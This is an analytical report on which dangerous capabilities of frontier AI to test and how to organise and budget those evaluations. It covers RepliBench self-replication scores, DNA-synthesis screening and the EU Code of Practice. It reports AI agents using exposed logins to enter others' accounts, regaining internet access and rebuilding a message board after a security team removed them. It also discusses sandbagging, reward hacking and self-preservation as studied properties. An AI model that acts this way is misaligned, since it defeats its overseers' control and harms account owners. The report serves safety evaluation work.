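In another 2025 experiment, Anthropic and the company Andon Labs had a Claude model run a small shop in Anthropic's office for about a month. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold some goods below cost, let customers talk it into discounts and lost money. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work. Nobody was trying to catch an illegitimate buyer, so the experiment is better evidence about a model's business sense than about covert procurement.

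An AI's access to payment tools can matter as much as its skill. UK AISI examined more than 1,000 public finance-related servers that connect AI systems to outside tools. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of the new servers let an AI carry out actions, such as transferring assets, instead of only reading data. New tools like these can let a model buy more without any change to the model, so a test result from before they were available may be too low.

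An AI may also get what it needs without buying it. During the Hugging Face incident, the agents used exposed login details to enter four accounts on other services. They relayed traffic through one and stored data in another, according to OpenAI. In AISI's case, later agents found and used accounts that an earlier agent had left behind.

Procurement matters less as intrusion gets easier, because an AI can obtain computers by either renting or hijacking them. Suppose a self-copying AI can rent computers half the time and hijack them 10% of the time, and the two are independent. It then obtains computers 1 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 55% of the time, so perfect procurement would add 45 percentage points. If it can hijack computers 90% of the time, it obtains them 95% of the time, and perfect procurement would add only 5 points.

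Human groups usually have simpler substitutes, such as their own savings or a member who can open an account. So although many pathways share online procurement, it probably isn't hard enough for most actors to be a testing priority. The main exception is an AI with no human help and weak intrusion skills, but the 2026 results suggest that leading models are no longer weak at intrusion.

### Physical materials and DNA-synthesis screening

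RepliBench doesn't include physical materials, and the organisers of laboratory trials generally supply them, so there is very little evidence on whether AI models help people obtain regulated goods. Such evidence would be hard to collect, because the outcome depends largely on the supplier's decision.

Synthetic DNA is the clearest example. Laboratories routinely order it from companies that make it to specification. Companies that screen their orders compare each requested sequence with those of dangerous organisms and toxins, and check whether the customer has a legitimate use for it.

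Governments have encouraged screening more than they have required it. In 2024, the United States published a framework under which federally funded researchers were to buy only from suppliers that screen. An executive order in May 2025 required officials to revise or replace it. The UK published voluntary guidance for companies in 2024.

Screening protects against a wider range of attackers than an AI developer's safeguards do. A developer can restrict only its own models, but a supplier that refuses a suspicious order stops the customer whether the plan came from a closed model, an open-weight model, a hired expert or a textbook. Screening therefore limits substitution, in the sense used earlier. Its effect depends on how many suppliers take part, so the argument for legally requiring it is mostly about coverage.

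Screening also affects how much a capability evaluation can show. If suppliers stop 99% of illegitimate customers, a group that must order DNA and tries once succeeds at most 1% of the time, however good its AI model is. If suppliers stop only half, the remaining protection has to come from the difficulty of the laboratory work, so tests of whether models make that work easier matter much more.

For procurement, testing the safeguard might make more sense than testing the AI. A government can work with suppliers to measure how reliably they catch suspicious orders. The result would apply to every AI model, while developers have to repeat a capability evaluation for each new release. Suppliers' methods would still need regular checks, because better AI design tools could make dangerous sequences harder to recognise.

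Obtaining physical materials is a good candidate for a chokepoint within the biological domain, where several pathways may depend on the same suppliers. It is a weaker candidate across domains, because the self-copying AI needs no DNA and a state weapons programme with its own facilities may not need outside suppliers.

### Persistence on acquired computers

Among the three example pathways, only the self-copying AI has to keep a model running on computers it has acquired. The ATT&CK catalogue also uses the name Persistence for human attackers' efforts to keep their access to a network, but those attackers usually need to maintain only a small program. A leading AI model needs a lot of specialised hardware for as long as it runs, and the hardware's owner is likely to notice the use or the bill.

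RepliBench is again the main source. It contains 86 tasks in 20 families, spread across the four parts described above. In the original study, the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 families, and on the hardest version of nine.

These scores use pass@10, which counts a task as solved if at least one of ten attempts succeeds. A model with a 7% chance of success on each attempt would pass about 52% of the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰). The measure is reasonable if the model can try again without consequences, but it overstates the model's chances at a step where one failure alerts the developer.

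UK AISI later reported results on 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models from summer 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models still struggled to copy themselves onto new computers and to keep their access. AISI thought at the time that models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where they would have to complete every stage in order, undetected.

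If a model completed each of the four parts 60% of the time, and the parts were independent, it would complete the whole sequence only about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The true figure could be higher if success on several parts depends on the same skill. It could also be lower, because the later parts were harder and the tests didn't include a developer looking for the copies.

The 2025 RepliBench scores appear to be the latest public ones, and they probably understate what current models can do, because models have since become much better at intrusion and other long tasks. Persistence may not have improved at the same rate. Irregular's evasion results, for example, barely changed between two models that performed very differently on Zero Energy.

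The July incident provides some indirect evidence that agents can recover from some attempts to stop them. OpenAI's agents regained internet access and rebuilt their message board after the security team had removed both. Hugging Face found that the agents' control system moved itself between public services. However, OpenAI supplied the computing power throughout, so the agents never had to solve the hardest part of persistence, keeping a large model running somewhere else.

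Some models don't need to complete all four parts. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, and a person who wants the model to spread can give it computers. A low score on obtaining weights would not be reassuring for such a model.

Persistence is therefore better described as a bottleneck in the self-copying pathway than as a chokepoint. It may still deserve an early test, because a model that can't keep itself running elsewhere remains within its developer's reach. Ranking capabilities by the number of pathways that need them would overlook this and give persistence a low priority.

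### Comparing the three capabilities

The table lists procurement as two capabilities, because the evidence and the substitutes are so different.

| Capability | Pathways that use it | Latest evidence on level | Main substitutes | Quality of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Infrastructure attack, theft of weights, self-copying AI if it hijacks | Solves a hardened network with no active defenders | Stolen passwords, insiders, open-weight models | Good: repeated tests in 2026 and real incidents |
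| Obtaining money and computing power | All three examples, though some actors already have enough | Among the strongest parts of RepliBench in 2025 | Savings, human helpers, hijacked computers | Limited: simplified tests from 2025 |
| Obtaining physical materials | Biological attack, some state weapons programmes | Largely unknown | Insiders, existing facilities | Poor |
| Persistence | Self-copying AI | Among the weakest parts of RepliBench in 2025 | People who provide computers | Limited: simplified tests from 2025, indirect evidence from 2026 |

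Intrusion is the only capability that is clearly useful in several domains, still difficult against some important targets, and supported by good evidence. Obtaining money and computing power is useful in at least as many pathways but is easier to replace. The other two capabilities are useful in fewer pathways, though lacking either could prevent a particular catastrophe.

Intrusion may have more evidence because it is easier to test, not because it matters more. It happens on computers, so evaluators can test it without recruiting anyone or shipping anything. The 2025 laboratory trial cost $1.9 million, which would pay for more than 11,000 runs of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, excluding the cost of building the range. If testers chose capabilities by the amount of existing evidence, they would keep choosing the one that is cheapest to measure.

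Testers might learn more from a test whose result they can't predict. They already expect a leading model to break into an undefended network, so they would probably learn little from testing that again. They are much less sure whether the model could keep a copy of itself running on rented computers while a security team searched for it. They could test this on an isolated network with simulated providers, which would avoid putting a real copy on the internet.

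The capabilities also overlap. A model that is good at intrusion can reach its own weights, hijack computers and get into accounts with money in them, so intrusion can help with two of RepliBench's four parts, obtaining weights and obtaining resources. Testers who assumed that these parts were independent would underestimate how much better hacking raises the chance of self-copying, and overestimate how much protection they get from requiring a model to fail several of the tests.

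### Long-duration autonomy and automated AI research

Long-duration autonomy, the ability to work on a task for hours or days without human help, is a rival candidate because an AI acting alone needs it in nearly every pathway. It has improved quickly outside cyber security too. AISI calculates from METR's data that the length of software tasks models can complete has doubled about every 4.2 months since late 2024, close to AISI's own pre-Mythos estimate for cyber tasks.

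Persistence may account for some of the progress in intrusion. GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly as good as GPT-6 Astra at Irregular's individual challenges, but only Astra could solve Zero Energy. One explanation is that Astra is better at keeping a long attack going. Another is that small differences in reliability compound over many steps. A model that completes 94% of steps would finish a chain of 32 independent steps only 14% of the time if it couldn't retry.

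AISI had the same difficulty when it tested open-weight models. When a model got stuck partway through a range, AISI couldn't tell from its progress alone whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan. Testers could distinguish the two by starting some runs just before the difficult step. A model that succeeds from there but not from the beginning probably lacks autonomy more than skill.

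Long-duration autonomy is a very broad chokepoint, close to "carry out a complicated project", the catch-all step mentioned earlier. A high score would be a good reason to run more specific tests, but it wouldn't show which pathway to worry about. Long-duration autonomy also matters less for misuse, because a person can supply the plan and take over when the model gets stuck.

Counting pathways creates the opposite problem for automated AI research, which would score zero because it isn't a step in any of the three examples. Yet it could raise a model's success rate at most steps in all three. Google and Anthropic treat it as a threat multiplier for this reason, as described earlier. A fault tree can represent it only indirectly, when analysts recalculate the tree with higher probabilities for many steps at once.

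A model that can break into a network is useful to an attacker immediately, while a model that speeds up AI research adds to most other risks only after someone has used it to build a better model. Developers may be able to test that next model before anyone uses it, but this depends on how quickly it arrives and on whether whoever builds it runs the tests, which a thief with stolen weights might not do.

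## The case for and against organising tests by risk domain

Several developers treat automated AI research as a risk domain with its own threshold. In late 2025 none of them had a domain for obtaining money or computing power, which is a step in all three example pathways. How a company divides risks into domains therefore affects what it tests.

METR compared the threat models in twelve companies' frameworks as of December 2025. Eleven covered biological or chemical weapons, eleven covered some form of cyber attack, and six covered automated AI research. Only Google DeepMind and NVIDIA listed manipulation, and only Magic, which develops coding models, listed self-copying by name.

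Some headings describe a field, such as biology, while others describe who or what causes the harm. Naver and xAI used only two headings, misuse and loss of control. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), some frameworks also separate deliberate misuse from harm that nobody intended. Chin reviewed earlier classifications of catastrophic AI risk and called them "fairly subjective". Chin suggests also describing each risk by features such as whether someone intends the harm. A safeguard such as checking customers' identities then applies to every risk of intentional harm, whatever the field.

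Frameworks include some shared steps, but usually within a single risk domain. In one of Meta's biological scenarios, a well-resourced group procures a dangerous agent and scales up production. OpenAI's highest biological threshold covers a model that completes the whole production process without human help, which requires autonomy as well as biological capability. METR's description of self-copying includes earning enough revenue to keep running.

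### The EU Code's separate list of capabilities

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary way for developers to comply with part of the EU's AI Act. Developers can also comply in other ways, and the Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules on 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The experts who chaired the drafting expected the rules on the most advanced models to cover only about 5 to 15 developers, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page.

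Developers who sign the Code must assess four "systemic risks": chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for others. The Code lists 14 capabilities that could lead to systemic risks, alone or in combination. It also lists 10 propensities, such as a tendency to resist changes to a goal, and 13 features of a model's setting, such as its access to tools and computing power.

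The Code doesn't assign each capability to a single risk, so a developer can count a capability towards several. The table gives examples, and its last column is illustrative.

| Step or skill | Nearest capability on the Code's list | Risks it could contribute to |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusion | Offensive cyber capabilities | Cyber offence, loss of control |
| Persistence | Self-replication | Loss of control, cyber offence |
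| Avoiding discovery by a developer | Evading human oversight | Loss of control |
| Persuasion | Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | Manipulation, loss of control, cyber offence |
| Obtaining money or computing power | None | Loss of control, cyber offence, weapons |

The two lists partly overlap. Offensive cyber and weapons capabilities are nearly the same as two of the systemic risks. Deception appears in the definitions of both loss of control and harmful manipulation.

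The Code returns to domains when developers have to make a decision. For each systemic risk, they must run evaluations, model how the harm could happen and estimate its probability and severity. For each of the four named risks, they must also define measurable tiers based on capabilities. They must then judge whether the "overall systemic risk" is acceptable, using a method they choose. An intrusion result could therefore count towards both the cyber tier and the loss-of-control tier, if the developer can justify both uses.

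### Interactions between capabilities

Critics of testing by domain worry that nobody measures what a model can do by combining skills from different domains. If one team tests biology and another tests hacking, neither may find out whether the model could break into a laboratory's ordering system and place a convincing order. Jackson and colleagues warn that looking at capabilities in isolation can lead evaluators to underestimate or overestimate risk.

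Uuk and colleagues found the same problem within a single domain. They identified eight properties that threat models link to loss of control, then judged the evidence for each. They drew 25 assessments from 19 studies, because some studies covered several properties.

| Property | Assessments | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness | 6 | Weakly implausible |
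| Agency (acting independently towards goals) | 3 | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how training scores a model) | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation | 2 | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative |
| Goal misgeneralisation (pursuing a goal that matched the intended one only in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible |

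"Weakly plausible" means that the studies support the property but have significant weaknesses, not that the property is improbable. The judgement on situational awareness is the least stable. A stricter reading of the studies would change it to "highly implausible", and a more generous one to "weakly plausible". This judgement is also probably out of date, because newer models more often recognise when they are being tested.

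Most of the studies examined one property mostly in isolation, although the properties may depend on each other. For example, a model that doesn't realise it is being tested can't deliberately do badly on the test. Ordinary skills such as searching the web or running code could also make a dangerous property more useful. Uuk and colleagues didn't combine their eight judgements into an estimate for loss of control, because nobody has a validated model of how the properties interact.

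This is a good criticism of narrow tests, but it doesn't favour testing shared steps over testing by domain. A test of intrusion alone is more isolated than a simulated attack on a power facility, where a model must combine intrusion with several other skills. Testing by domain can therefore measure interactions within a pathway quite well. It is worse at finding interactions that cross domains, as when a cyber test led to the Hugging Face intrusion. To find more interactions of this kind, testers could build simulations that combine steps from different domains, such as earning money, renting servers and then using them to attack a network.

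### Duplicated tests

The earlier table of three pathways gives a rough idea of how many tests teams could save by sharing results. If each pathway had its own team testing every step, including both of the self-copying AI's routes, the three teams would run 5, 6 and 6 tests, 17 in total. The table has only 11 different steps, so sharing would save six tests.

The saving is smaller if some steps have the same name but involve different tasks. Renting servers and buying laboratory supplies probably need separate tests. Avoiding discovery might need three, since hiding from a company's security staff, from the police and from an AI developer are different tasks. These changes would bring the total to 14 tests and reduce the saving to three.

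The tests that are easiest to share, such as intrusion tests, tend to be far cheaper than laboratory trials, so sharing would probably reduce the number of tests by a larger percentage than it would reduce spending.

Developers can avoid some duplication while still organising tests by domain. The Code encourages them to share evaluation methods and infrastructure, and they don't have to repeat assessments that are still appropriate. Some repetition is useful, because a second team may notice a mistake in the first team's test.

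### Capabilities that no team owns

In METR's comparison, the framework of G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, covered only biological threats and offensive cyber security. If a model became very good at opening accounts and hiding payments, it wouldn't be obvious which team should test that ability. The biology team might think of it as fraud, and the cyber team might ignore it because it doesn't involve breaking into anything.

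Companies don't seem to have good processes for catching such cases. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored most of the twelve frameworks close to zero for identifying previously unknown risks. Ziosi and colleagues note that categories can speed up decisions about what to assess, but that general-purpose models don't fit neatly into one. A company could also describe a system so that it falls into a less strict category.

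The simplest solution is for a developer to make one person responsible for capabilities that fall between domains. The Code already requires open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour, and that person could pass the results to every relevant team.

Dividing all the work by the steps that pathways share would create the opposite problem. If one team tested intrusion and another tested procurement, there might be no one responsible for judging whether a model makes a biological attack more likely. This gap seems worse, because the decision to release a model depends on that judgment.

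### Shared capabilities and loss of control

Uuk and colleagues remark that tests of replication and persuasion are also relevant to misuse. That is a good argument for spending more on these tests, provided they are valid for both purposes, but it doesn't apply to everything on their list. Goal misgeneralisation, reward hacking and self-preservation are mostly about what a model tends to do, and a criminal who wants help with an attack doesn't need a model that resists shutdown. A programme that tested only for steps shared with misuse would probably leave these properties out, even though they could determine whether a capable model ever tries to escape.

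Uuk and colleagues themselves recommend analysing misuse separately from loss of control. Loss of control comes from within the AI system, so it requires different safeguards, although it could also make a cyber or weapons attack possible. Separate analysis is compatible with shared tests, because two teams can draw different conclusions from the same replication test.

It is also unclear which capabilities loss of control requires. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research reviewed definitions of loss of control for a playbook aimed at policymakers and found no consensus on how capable an AI would have to be. Some researchers seem to think it would have to be more intelligent than humans, and others refer specifically to superintelligence. Computer scientist Stuart Russell's definition requires only a "sufficiently capable machine".

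If experts disagree about which capabilities loss of control requires, a low score on any one capability can't rule it out. The number of loss-of-control pathways that include a given step also depends on whose account the tester uses.

Stix and colleagues therefore focus on where people use an AI system, what it can reach and what they authorise it to do. For example, an assistant that manages a calendar doesn't need a payment account. Removing the account makes unauthorised purchases harder, however good the model is at buying things. This precaution seems sensible and doesn't require agreement about capabilities. But it works only while someone trustworthy controls the system, so it wouldn't help much against a person who had stolen the model's weights.

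### What domains are good for

Domain teams have specialist knowledge that is hard to replace. A general testing team could easily have missed the wrong DNA fragments discovered in the reanalysis of the 2025 laboratory trial. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that useful risk estimates require experts who understand both AI and the field in question, and that such people are rare.

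Some of this knowledge is also secret. The Code mentions "proxy evaluations for classified materials", which let testers use a stand-in for information they can't share. Keeping weapons tests within a small, vetted team limits how many people see the details. A complete list of the steps in every known pathway would help find chokepoints, but it could help an attacker too. Secrecy is less of a concern for steps like renting a server, so a central team could probably test those without access to the rest of the pathway.

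Safeguards are often organised by domain too. A developer can refuse to help most users make a pathogen more dangerous, because few people have a legitimate reason to ask. But refusing to help people buy things or carry out long projects would make the model much less useful. Many capabilities appear in several pathways because they are useful for almost everything, legal or illegal. When a test shows that a model has such a capability, the developer may have no obvious way to restrict its use.

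Intrusion is somewhere in between. The Frontier Model Forum points out that finding a software flaw helps defenders fix it and attackers exploit it. Developers can still limit the most advanced functions to trusted users, as OpenAI did with Astra. Deciding which functions to restrict takes cyber expertise, and the restrictions have to change as people fix old flaws and discover new ones.

Legal duties and official mandates also refer to domains. A developer that tested only shared steps would still have to work out what the results mean for each of the Code's four risks. Government institutes cover different domains. According to Uuk and colleagues, South Korea's institute covers loss of control, while the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation mainly works on cyber security and on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

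Legal categories can cross domains when there is a reason. Under the Code, developers have five days to report a serious cyber security breach, whether a person attacked a computer system or a model copied its own weights. A shared deadline makes sense because the same team may have to respond in both cases.

Organising tests by domain can also make responsibility clearer, since one person can answer for the decision on biological risk, but only if companies assign that responsibility. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the median company scored 0% for having an executive in charge of risk, and only Anthropic described such a role in detail. The Code requires clear responsibilities at each level of management but doesn't require companies to assign them by domain.

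### Three testing programmes

A developer could organise its tests by domain, by shared step, or in two stages that combine them. In the two-stage option, the developer first runs inexpensive tests of shared steps as an early warning. If a result is worrying, the developer then runs end-to-end tests in each domain that the step affects.

| Programme | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
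| By domain | Results lead directly to decisions about safeguards and legal duties | Capabilities between domains may go untested |
| By shared step | Fewer tests, and earlier notice of progress that affects many pathways | Results don't show whether any pathway would succeed |
| Mixed | Expensive tests happen only when there is a reason for them | The early tests can miss progress in one domain |

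The Code already has a similar two-stage structure. Developers run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they choose in advance, for example after a certain amount of training. They run a full assessment at least before putting a model on the market, and sooner if the early results warrant it. The Code doesn't require the early tests to cover shared steps, but a developer could choose tests that do.

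The two stages also need different kinds of evidence. Jackson and colleagues suggest that rough estimates may be enough for setting priorities, while enforcing a threshold may require conservative assumptions and an upper bound on the risk. A count of pathways could help set priorities even though it isn't adequate for enforcing a threshold.

The mixed programme saves less money the more often the early tests raise an alarm. Suppose a developer trains six models a year and an end-to-end test costs $2 million in each of three domains. Testing every model in every domain costs $36 million. If the early tests raise an alarm for only two models, the cost falls to $12 million plus the cost of the early tests. If they raise an alarm for all six, the developer saves nothing. This could easily happen with a broad capability such as long-duration autonomy, which has improved with almost every new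 generation of models.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. A model could become much better at virology while staying about the same at intrusion and procurement, and tests of intrusion and procurement would not detect the change. The first stage therefore also needs a few tests of the main bottlenecks in each domain. With these, the mixed programme seems better than either alternative, although it differs less from current practice than the proposal to test shared steps first might suggest.

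### Which tests are worth paying for

Whichever programme a developer chooses, it needs a way to divide its testing budget. One simple rule is to value a test by multiplying the chance that it changes a decision by how much better the new decision would be. A test that can't change a decision is worth nothing, even if the capability it measures is very dangerous.

Suppose a developer is deciding whether to add safeguards against a capability. If the model has the capability, the expected harm without safeguards is 200 units for each pathway that uses it. Safeguards prevent all of this harm but have drawbacks equivalent to 20 units of harm. Without a test, the developer adds safeguards if it expects more than 20 units of harm without them.

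With one pathway and a 1% chance that the model has the capability, the expected harm is 2 units. Safeguards would use 20 units, so the developer adds none. A perfect test would find the capability 1% of the time, and the developer would then add safeguards and prevent 200 units of harm. The test is therefore worth 0.01 × (200 − 20) = 1.8 units.

If the chance is 50%, the expected harm is 100 units, and the developer would add safeguards even without the test. The test can then help only by showing that the safeguards aren't needed, which saves 20 units half of the time, so it is worth 0.5 × 20 = 10 units.

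| Chance that the model has the capability | Worth of a perfect test, one pathway | Worth of a perfect test, four pathways |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.8 | 7.8 |
| 10% | 18 | 18 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 |
| 99.9% | 0.02 | 0.02 |

Going from one pathway to four makes the test over four times as valuable when the model probably lacks the capability, but makes no difference in the other rows. Once the expected harm is high enough, the developer adds safeguards without waiting for a test, and more pathways only strengthen that decision. The number of pathways is therefore most useful for choosing early-warning tests of capabilities that models probably don't have yet.

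Repeating a test that nearly every frontier model already passes is worth very little, no matter how many pathways use the step. Nearly every frontier model can probably now break into a small, undefended network. The test in the last row is worth at most 0.02 units however bad the catastrophe would be, so this conclusion doesn't depend on a precise estimate of the harm.

Testing for self-copying was a better use of the budget between 2023 and 2025, when success rates on UK AISI's tests rose sharply. Few catastrophe pathways depend on it, but results were changing quickly enough that a new test could have altered a developer's plans.

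Imperfect tests are worth less, and sometimes nothing. Suppose there is one pathway, the model has a 50% chance of having the capability, and the test misses the capability half of the time. A model that fails still has a one in three chance of having the capability, because a quarter of all models would have it and fail, while half would lack it and fail. The expected harm is about 67 units, so the developer keeps the safeguards. It would also keep them if the model passed, so the test can't change the decision.

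The same rule can help identify redundant tests. Suppose two tests each have a 10% chance of leading to the same safeguards. Running both raises the chance to 19% if their results are independent, but leaves it at 10% if their results always agree. Scores on different capabilities tend to rise together, so a second test will often add less than its designers expect.

The rule relies on cost-benefit analysis, which Ziosi and colleagues warn is poorly suited to decisions with high stakes and great uncertainty, partly because some harms are hard to quantify. They mention robust decision making as an alternative, in which analysts check how each option performs across many possible futures. A developer could do something similar by repeating the calculation with different estimates and choosing tests that rank near the top each time.

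The rule also applies to one decision at a time. Once a developer knows that a model has a capability, it may still need to find out whether its safeguards work and how much further the capability extends. Under the Code, developers who use capability tiers must define at least one tier that the model hasn't reached, so if a model passes every existing test, its developer has reason to write a harder one.
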